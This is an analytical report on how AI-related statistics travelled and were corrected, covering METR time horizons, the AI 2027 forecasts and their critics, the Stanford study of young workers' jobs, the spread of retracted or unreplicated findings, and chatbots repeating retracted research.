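People also mistakenly take the horizon to be how long a model can work alone, or assume that a two-hour horizon means they can hand over all their two-hour tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculated that it would take another 14 months of progress for a model's success rate on a task to rise from 50% to 80%.

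The tasks also favour AI in some ways, because they have clear instructions and a computer can mark the answers. On tasks where the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that the time people took was a good guide overall to how hard a task was for AI, although the pattern changed for tasks that took them 2 to 30 minutes.

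### "AI 2027" and its critics

The best-known forecast to use the trend accompanied "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. US vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview in May 2025.

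Lifland explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's dates were close to what Kokotajlo's median forecast was when the writing began, and the team had mostly finished by the time METR published its graph. METR's trend therefore did not determine the dates, but the team also published a model to support them. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend until AI became a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that a top company's best engineer could do, only much faster and more cheaply.

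In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of this model. Its main target, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, was the assumption that growth might be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple example shows how powerful this assumption is. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time, an infinite number of doublings takes only:

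7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

With a 5% reduction, it takes 140 months. A few years of noisy data are hardly enough to tell the two apart. Titotal also showed that many different curves fitted the past data and that the model reproduced that data poorly. He argued that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support.

Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected most of the criticism in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, but they admitted several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. The model's poor fit to past data was largely due to a bug. Correcting the errors found by titotal and another critic, along with a few smaller changes, moved the trend method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland's own forecast had already been 2030 because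 he did not fully trust the model.

They agreed that many curves fitted the data but argued that a flawed model was better than intuition alone. They also defended superexponential growth, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. If anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must speed up at some point, but the argument does not show when. The METR author made a similar point about the AI Futures Project's later model, in which changing one assumption about this growth could put the date for fully automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

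Newspapers caused further confusion when the group released that later model in December 2025. Stories in the Guardian and elsewhere reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for AI's possible destruction of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project objected that some of these stories had compared the old most likely year with a new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. When "AI 2027" came out, 2027 was the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians prominently.

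The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts in the other direction. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August the project had concluded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the forecasters chose the inputs for each method and admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Some of the evidence on the speed-up came from Anthropic's surveys of its own staff.

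### Which forecasts were too fast and which too slow

Enough of these predictions can now be compared with what happened. Some are from AI Futures Project's "AI 2027", which the group graded itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The others are median forecasts from a survey of 421 people by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which Epoch AI helped to analyse.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Verdict |
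|---|---|---|---|
| "AI 2027": SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Survey: Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Survey: OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Survey: FrontierMath (hard maths), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Survey: yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |

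Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified even though contamination had raised those scores. Faulty tests may be part of the reason. If the 82 faulty problems could not be solved without inside knowledge, even a perfect model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, below a forecast of 88%.

Scores are also hard to compare because companies tested their models on different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. There can be good technical reasons for leaving problems out, but a score of 75% on 477 problems becomes about 72% if the missing 23 count as failures.

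The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in "AI 2027". By August it had raised the estimate to 70–90%, which meant the scenario was still too fast, but by less than the project had first thought.

Horizons have so far grown faster than METR's original trend. At a doubling every seven months, they should have grown about 2.4 times in the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published the trend. The METR author put the actual growth at about six times.

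## Whether AI is taking young workers' jobs: one finding tested on other data

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what AI can do, but economists have to look at employment records to find out whether employers already need fewer people because of it. The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 working paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. It reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

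The records came from ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Toner-Rodgers never named the company behind his data, but ADP's research arm wrote about the Stanford study the week it came out. ADP, which supports the Stanford lab, does not release individual records, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. But the exposure scores and several government employment datasets are public, so other economists could soon use them to test the finding.

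### How the study measured exposure

An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work AI could speed up, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses AI. The main measure comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that make up each occupation. As Meng and Chen (2026) explain in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need extra software:

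exposure = share of tasks the model could speed up alone + ½ × share that need extra software

If a job has ten equally important tasks, and the model could speed up four on its own and two more with extra software, the job scores 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, because tasks that need extra software count half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service agents rank high, and health aides are in the least exposed group.

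They also used data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers' employment had fallen in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, but not where they mostly used it to learn or to improve their own work.

The sample had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, including at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly household survey, reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages, so it has few young workers in any one occupation.

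### Comparing jobs within a firm

Suppose a rise in interest rates hurts software companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs. Those workers would fall behind even if AI had no effect. To remove shocks like this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted an equation to each age group separately:

log E(yᵢⱼₜ) = αᵢⱼ + βᵢₜ + γⱼₜ

Here y is the number of workers that firm i employs in exposure group j in month t, and E(y) is its expected value. α is the usual size of that group at that firm, and β is anything that changes all the firm's groups by the same proportion that month. γ is the remaining change relative to the least exposed group.

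Imagine a firm with 100 young workers in highly exposed jobs and 100 in barely exposed ones. If it loses a big customer and cuts both groups to 90, β absorbs the whole change and γ is zero. If the exposed group falls to 80 and the other to 90, the exposed group has lost ground:

1 − 80/90 = 11%

The real estimate was almost the same, a fall of 12 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm). That is also a fall of about 11%, so the published 13% appears to be a conversion in the wrong direction:

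1 − e^(−0.12) = 11.3%, but e^0.12 − 1 = 12.7%

The second result is how far the least exposed group had pulled ahead. The error is small and doesn't affect the argument.

More seriously, β removes only shocks that hit the whole firm. If firms hired too many young programmers in 2021 and then stopped, the drop would appear in the equation as an effect of exposure.

### From 13% to 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16% in November 2025, then published a substantial revision in August 2026 with a new headline figure of 19%. The 19% measures something different from the two earlier figures, so the three do not show a steady rise.

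| Version | Headline number | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 13% | Most exposed fifth of occupations against the least exposed, within firms, to July 2025 |
| November 2025 | 16% | The same, to September 2025 |
| August 2026 | 19% | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, with no adjustment for firms, to June 2026 |

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the others:

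1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%

By this measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in about a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simpler comparison because it requires no modelling choices. But the within-firm estimate had also weakened after they improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. With the original method and the corrected data, the fall for the most exposed group is only 5.3 log points, and chance alone would produce a result that large about a quarter of the time. The second most exposed group still shows a clear fall of 12.8 points. With looser rules about which firms to include, both groups show significant falls, of 6.8 and 11.3 points.

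Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose all of this in an appendix to the revised paper and mention the sensitivity in a plain-language note on the revision. They also now call their results descriptive and state as their first finding that AI has not caused widespread job losses. But the title still describes the results as facts about AI's "Employment Effects", and anyone who wants an earlier version from the paper's official page has to email the lab.

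### Tests of the same claim

The closest independent test uses government records that link workers to their employers. In the US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) compared industries within states and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. These records are not limited to ADP's customers, so the agreement with the ADP finding is reassuring. But they classify people by industry, so a hospital's receptionists and nursing aides get the same exposure score.

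Meng and Chen used the same records and the CPS. In the CPS, young workers in exposed occupations fell behind by only about 2% up to June 2025, roughly the period of the original Stanford paper. The survey is too small to detect a gap much below 11% reliably, so this result doesn't contradict the payroll data. From July 2025 to September 2026 the gap was about 12%, with a plausible range of 2% to 21%. That gap shrinks to 2% if every combination of occupation and state counts equally, whatever its size.

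They also used the government records for 21 states to compare the recent period with two earlier recessions and their aftermaths. The table shows their results converted to percentages.

| Change in employment | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
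| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Young exposed workers, relative to the rest | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row takes the difference between exposed and other industries for young workers and subtracts the same difference for older workers. The resulting gap is about the same in all three periods, and the first two came long before ChatGPT, so something other than AI can produce this pattern. But the US was not in a recession in the most recent period, and the recent gap is well outside the usual range for 2004–2019 when Meng and Chen exclude the 2008–09 recession.

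Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves compared ADP's data with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the CPS. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at ADP's clients grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but run in opposite directions in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates in 2024, which may explain part of the difference. ADP's clients also tend to be large, and the main sample leaves out firms that opened after January 2021, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside the sample.

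### Tests of related claims

Other researchers have looked at whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors, which comes closer to testing whether AI is the cause. According to Meng and Chen, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used CVs and job postings and found that junior hiring slowed at US firms that had adopted AI. In the UK, firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

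Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish administrative records and first reported that AI had minimal effects on earnings and hours. Meng and Chen report that the 2026 version of the study found no early-career decline specific to AI adoption. This is good evidence against a universal effect, but Danish employers may respond to AI differently from American ones.

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks changes in the mix of occupations across the whole US workforce and has found no link between AI exposure and unemployment. This is compatible with the Stanford finding. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment would barely change the total.

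Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years". Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked the CPS for June, July and August and found no such spike. They also found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

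People who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed, so unemployment figures could hide a fall in hiring. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* summarises a study by Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who found that the decline comes mainly from fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force. Fairlie and Wu tried to allow for this by adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking, and still found no significant increase.

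### Rival explanations

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher rates could explain some of the relative decline in employment in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the most exposed occupations are generally less sensitive to interest rates, and that adjusting for sensitivity changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on office work. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Monetary policy is unlikely to explain all of the decline, since the gap kept widening after rates had started to fall.

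The gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they drop technology firms. It should shrink a lot if the main cause were technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The same is true if the main cause were a 2022 change to US tax law, which made programmers more expensive by stopping companies from deducting the full cost of software development straight away.

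The decline also began before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then started to fall. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it was back where it had started, and it has since fallen about 17 points further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only the end of a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped at the old level. That is reasonable, but AI can't have started a decline that was already under way. The revision of their paper is more careful than the first version, which claimed that exposure did not meaningfully predict young workers' employment in earlier years.

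Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 to 9 points. In a larger sample of firms with a shorter history, the gap falls from 19 to 6 points, and the remaining 6 could be chance. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Exposed jobs that need no degree have declined too, so education is probably not the whole explanation.

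Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP data and got the opposite result.

The best evidence that AI is involved is that the fall in employment differs by how people use it. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and this link weakens steadily with age. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Meng and Chen found a difference between kinds of use in the same direction in the Current Population Survey, but their estimate was too imprecise to confirm the result.

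### How the finding reached policymakers

On the day the paper was released, TIME's headline, *A New Stanford Analysis Reveals Who's Losing Jobs to AI*, presented a correlation as a cause. "Losing" is also misleading if the decline comes mainly from reduced hiring, because most of the people affected never had the jobs. A Fortune headline (Lichtenberg 2026, *'It's not going away'*) credited Brynjolfsson with having "called the AI entry-level jobs crisis early". Six weeks later, the revised paper described its findings as "early, descriptive indicators".

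Official documents presented the finding more cautiously. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, cites the August 2025 version as part of "a mixed picture", alongside the Yale result and a study that found employment gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the evidence as mixed.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) mentions only "concerns" about entry-level work and links to both the Stanford paper and a critique. Its author, Elizabeth Weber Handwerker, had to remove Toner-Rodgers's study from an earlier note. None of these passages gives the 13% figure, so none needed correcting when the Stanford researchers replaced it.

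In May 2025, three months before the paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The prediction did not come from the paper, whose November version cites it as background. The paper found a relative decline in employment among workers in their early twenties, most of it from slower hiring, which does not show that the prediction is coming true.

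### Why layoff counts are weak evidence

Some counts of AI's effect on jobs add up the layoffs that companies blame on AI, so they depend on what employers choose to announce. A company with falling sales may blame AI for job cuts to make them look like progress, while another may replace people with AI without saying so. A company might also lay people off to pay for AI equipment, even if it has no software that can do their work.

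Layoffs are also the wrong measure of this effect, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates can employ fewer of them without laying anyone off. In the ADP data, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in barely exposed ones. Unemployment insurance claims are a better source on job losses because they don't rely on a company's explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California claims by Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

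In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, along with positions they left unfilled because of AI. Including unfilled positions would help, but companies would still decide what to attribute to AI.

### Young workers in late 2026

Young Americans as a group are almost as likely to have a job as they were before ChatGPT. In the CPS, 72.0% of 22-to-25-year-olds were employed between July 2025 and September 2026, compared with 72.3% in the first ten months of 2022 and 73.7% in 2019. In the ADP sample, employment grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2%.

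Some of young workers' difficulties have little to do with exposure to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. But even if the job market is weak for everyone, AI could have an additional effect in exposed jobs.

The relative decline in those jobs is probably real, because it appears in payroll data, Census Bureau records and, more recently and less clearly, the CPS. The 19% figure describes ADP's clients, and the national figure may well be smaller. AI is a plausible cause of part of the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

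A stronger test would link each firm's use of AI to its hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't do this because ADP hides the firms' identities, so they compared states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and by much less in the states where they use it least. That is what one would expect if AI were responsible, but the states also differ in many other ways.

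## How the claims travelled: what the cases share and where they differ

Official documents could cite the Stanford paper without its 13%, but most of the other claims were repeated as a number with little else. In the table, "too high" means the number made AI's effect look larger than the evidence supported. Each lag is the time from publication to the event named beside it. These events differ, so the lags are only roughly comparable.

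| Claim and source | What went wrong | Direction | Who caught it | Correction lag | Use in forecasts or policy | Was that use corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% more new materials; MIT student's preprint | Nobody can verify the data | Too high | A computer scientist elsewhere, then MIT | Just under 6 months, to MIT's disavowal | Briefing for Congress, ECB speech | Briefing yes, speech no |
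| ChatGPT's effect on learning is 0.867; journal article | Data errors, and an average of unlike studies | Too high | Two researchers in Norway | 351 days, to retraction | None known | – |
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks; MIT Sloan working paper | Wrong categories | Too high | Security researchers | Almost 7 months, to withdrawal | None known | – |
| 95% of company AI pilots fail; report from an MIT project | Misreading of its own chart | Too low | A business professor and an industry analyst | No formal correction; critics found the error within two weeks of the headlines | Guest speaker's slides on the World Bank's website | No |
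| A chatbot query uses ten times the electricity of a search; journal commentary | Lost caveats, then newer systems | Too high | Epoch AI | Over a year, to a new estimate | IEA, Goldman Sachs and EPRI reports | No known correction |
| AI cuts programmers' time by 55.8%, or adds 19%; randomised trials | Overgeneralisation, then newer systems | Both | METR, for its own 19% | 7 months, to METR's follow-up | Economic analysis of Copilot | No known correction |
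| Scores on SWE-bench Verified; OpenAI's benchmark | Contamination and faulty tests | Both | OpenAI | 18 months, to OpenAI's audit | Forecasts of AI progress | No; forecasters graded themselves on the original scores |
| Young workers' jobs down 13%; Stanford working paper | Sensitive to method, cause unproven | Unclear | The authors | 12 months, to a revised paper | White House report, without the number | Not needed |

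Outsiders found the problem in the first five cases. In the last three, the people who produced the number revised it themselves. It is probably easier to announce that a result is out of date, or that a test is no longer useful, than to admit that it was wrong from the start.

Correcting a number also rarely led to changes in documents that had already used it. The Congressional Research Service is the only official body in the table known to have revised what it had published.

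### Five patterns and their exceptions

Three of the eight claims carried MIT's name, which made them seem more thoroughly checked than they were. One came from a student's preprint, and the other two had not been through a journal's peer review. A claim can also become associated with a trusted name later. Many readers credited the education review to *Nature*, and journalists credited EPRI with an electricity ratio that a doctoral student had calculated. However, METR's 19% figure spread even though METR had no comparable reputation outside AI circles.

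The eight claims were chosen because each was known by a number, so they can't show that numbers spread better than words. They do show that a number can lose its qualifiers as it is repeated. "At most" disappeared from the electricity estimate, and "experienced developers working on their own projects" often disappeared from METR's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this problem by giving ranges for the productivity gains from AI, usually 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. A careless writer could still quote only the 60%, but the full range is in the same sentence.

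Several of the sources were hard to check. Toner-Rodgers's company was anonymous, ADP's payroll records are confidential, OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's electricity use, and readers had to fill in a form to request the report on failed pilots. Anyone could download the ransomware paper and add up its tables, but the trade press repeated its 80% figure without doing so.

Some of these findings came from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Two of the ransomware paper's authors worked for a security company, people working on AI agents wrote the 95% report, and most of the first Copilot trial's authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. But the materials study, the worst case in the table, came from a student with no product to sell. Google also had a commercial interest in its electricity figure, which is better evidence than the independent estimate it replaced. A conflict of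 interest is a reason to check a number more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the number is right.

Results also spread more easily when people want them to be true. Economists wanted data on AI and science, while people who doubted the AI boom welcomed the 95% and 19% figures. This pattern is the hardest to test, because one can find an eager audience for almost any famous claim after the fact. The cases at least suggest that both enthusiasts and sceptics are prone to accepting results they want to be true.

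### Exaggeration in press releases

Researchers have used much larger samples to study how findings spread in other fields. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the journal article behind each one and any national news coverage (668 stories in all). They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, an article might report that people who drink wine have higher cancer rates, while the press release says that wine increases the risk of cancer.

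| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in material that universities had approved. Exaggerating didn't clearly help universities get coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. There was also no sign that caveats made journalists less likely to cover a release.

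The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with UK press releases from 2014 and 2015. A related paper, *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that the link between overstated releases and overstated news remained strong. It also found that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their results. Press officers may have responded to the criticism, but the confidence intervals overlap and, according to the paper, the fall could be a natural fluctuation.

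The ransomware claim fits this research well, since MIT Sloan had promoted an overstated version before the trade press repeated it. But some readers overgeneralised METR's 19% figure even though METR had presented it carefully. A careful source seems to make careful coverage more likely without guaranteeing it, as the last column of the table also implies.

### What happens after a failed replication

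Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Those that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times a year than those that succeeded, and the gap did not close significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of the later citations, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

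*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* reported a gap of 153 citations over the papers' whole lives. It expressed this as "153 times less", meaning 153 fewer citations, and UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated the phrase. Most readers would take it for a ratio, so a finding about the spread of unreliable research was itself publicized with a misleading number. The statistician Andrew Gelman complained about the wording in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper.

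Gelman and Carol Ting also objected to how Serra-Garcia and Gneezy divided papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" according to whether one repeat study reached statistical significance, since a repeat can miss that threshold by chance. The objection has some force, because the result weakened when Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the effect in the repeat study instead. By that measure, a full replication was associated with 85 fewer citations than a complete failure, and the difference was only marginally significant.

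The cause is also uncertain. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to interesting results. A commenter on Gelman's post offered the simpler explanation that surprising results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more citations, even if reviewers treat every paper alike.

Two other studies found that papers kept most of their citations after a failed replication or a critical comment, but the studies disagree about whether citations fell at all. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that citations fell by an average of 14% relative to what they would otherwise have been, with the fall growing over time. Ankel-Peters and Fiala, in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010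 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and citations of the original papers did not change, even where a comment identified serious problems.

None of this work covers AI papers specifically, and researchers may cite a paper for its method or to disagree with it. Still, the work suggests that METR's follow-up is unlikely to displace the 19% figure.

### What happens after a retraction

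A retraction is a much clearer signal than a failed replication, but it usually comes late. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021), in *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, compared 3,851 retracted papers with similar papers from the same journals. In the six months after publication, the retracted papers got more attention on social media, on blogs and in the news, including in outlets with high-quality science reporting. On Twitter, this was still true when the researchers left out posts that criticised the papers.

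Attention to the papers had mostly faded by the time the journals acted. In the two months before retraction, 80.2% of them received no mentions. Attention to the education review faded in the same way, but attention to the electricity ratio did not, because writers could use it in any new story about AI and energy. Most of these writers probably never opened the commentary, so they would not have seen a notice attached to it.

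Policy documents are slower to produce and stay in use for longer. Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023), in *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature*, searched three databases and found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted research, which they note is similar to some benchmarks for unretracted research. Positive citations were twice as common as negative ones and often came after the retraction. The researchers also interviewed people who had written the documents and concluded that some kinds of policy organisation were better than others at spotting bad research.

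The 2.3% is a share of retracted papers, not of policy documents, and it covers only formally retracted work. Only one of the eight claims came from a paper that a journal retracted, the education review, and that claim is among those with no known official use. A search for retracted papers would have missed Lagarde's reference to the materials study.

Reference works can also be slow to reflect retractions. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes research on Wikipedia articles that cite retracted papers. Editors fixed many of these citations quickly, but the median correction took 3.68 years.

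### AI systems that repeat retracted findings

People increasingly ask chatbots what the research shows, which gives bad findings another way to spread. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 prominent studies 30 times each. All the studies had been retracted or were otherwise doubtful, but none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned this. The researchers also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. It answered "yes" or something similar about two-thirds of the time, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

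The quality test was a little unfair, because it didn't ask about retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models directly whether papers had been retracted. The models received the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Each model wrongly classified between 82% and 88% of these papers as not retracted. When the models did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They rarely flagged sound papers as retracted, doing so in only 28 of tens of thousands of answers.

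An offline model can only use what it learned in training, whereas a chatbot with web access can look for a retraction notice. Web access seems to help, but not enough. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. The scoring was strict, and an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong.

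Results also vary a lot between models. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested models with one question on each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek one. DeepSeek's low count may not mean that it identified the papers as retracted, since ChatGPT was also the best at finding the specific paper behind each question.

All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current systems search the web far more readily. But most of the eight claims have no retraction notice for them to find. A chatbot that looks up the 95% figure will find hundreds of pages that repeat it and a few that explain the chart.

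### How a study enters a forecast

Daron Acemoglu's calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (April 2024) is a good example of how experiments turn into forecasts. It estimates how much AI will raise, over ten years, total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists most of the calculation's inputs.

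1. Two teams ran experiments. In one, people finished writing tasks in 40% less time with ChatGPT. In the other, call-centre workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour.
2. Acemoglu averaged the two results to get 27%, and used this as the saving in labour costs on every task that AI would affect.
3. He took an estimate that AI could help with 19.9% of the work in the US economy, and another that automation would be profitable for 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying them gives 4.6%.
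4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of these tasks, so he multiplied the three figures:

4.6% × 27% × 57% = 0.71%

A later version used an overall cost saving of 14.4% instead of 15.4% (27% × 57%), and the result fell slightly:

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Each step stretches the evidence. Two experiments, on writing and customer service, stand in for all the tasks AI might affect. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (AI that interprets images), not chatbots. The average also combines a cut in time with a rise in output, but this makes little difference here. Resolving 14% more problems an hour means spending 12% less time on each, which would lower the average only from 27% to 26%.

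The choice of experiment matters more. Using either one alone gives these results.

| Labour saving | April 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (call centre only) | 0.37% | 0.34% |
| 27% (average of both) | 0.71% | 0.66% |
| 40% (writing only) | 1.05% | 0.98% |

The highest forecast is almost three times the lowest. But even the highest, 1.05% over a decade, is only about 0.1% a year. Acemoglu's conclusion that the gains would be modest therefore holds whichever experiment he trusted, though it depends much more on the 4.6%.

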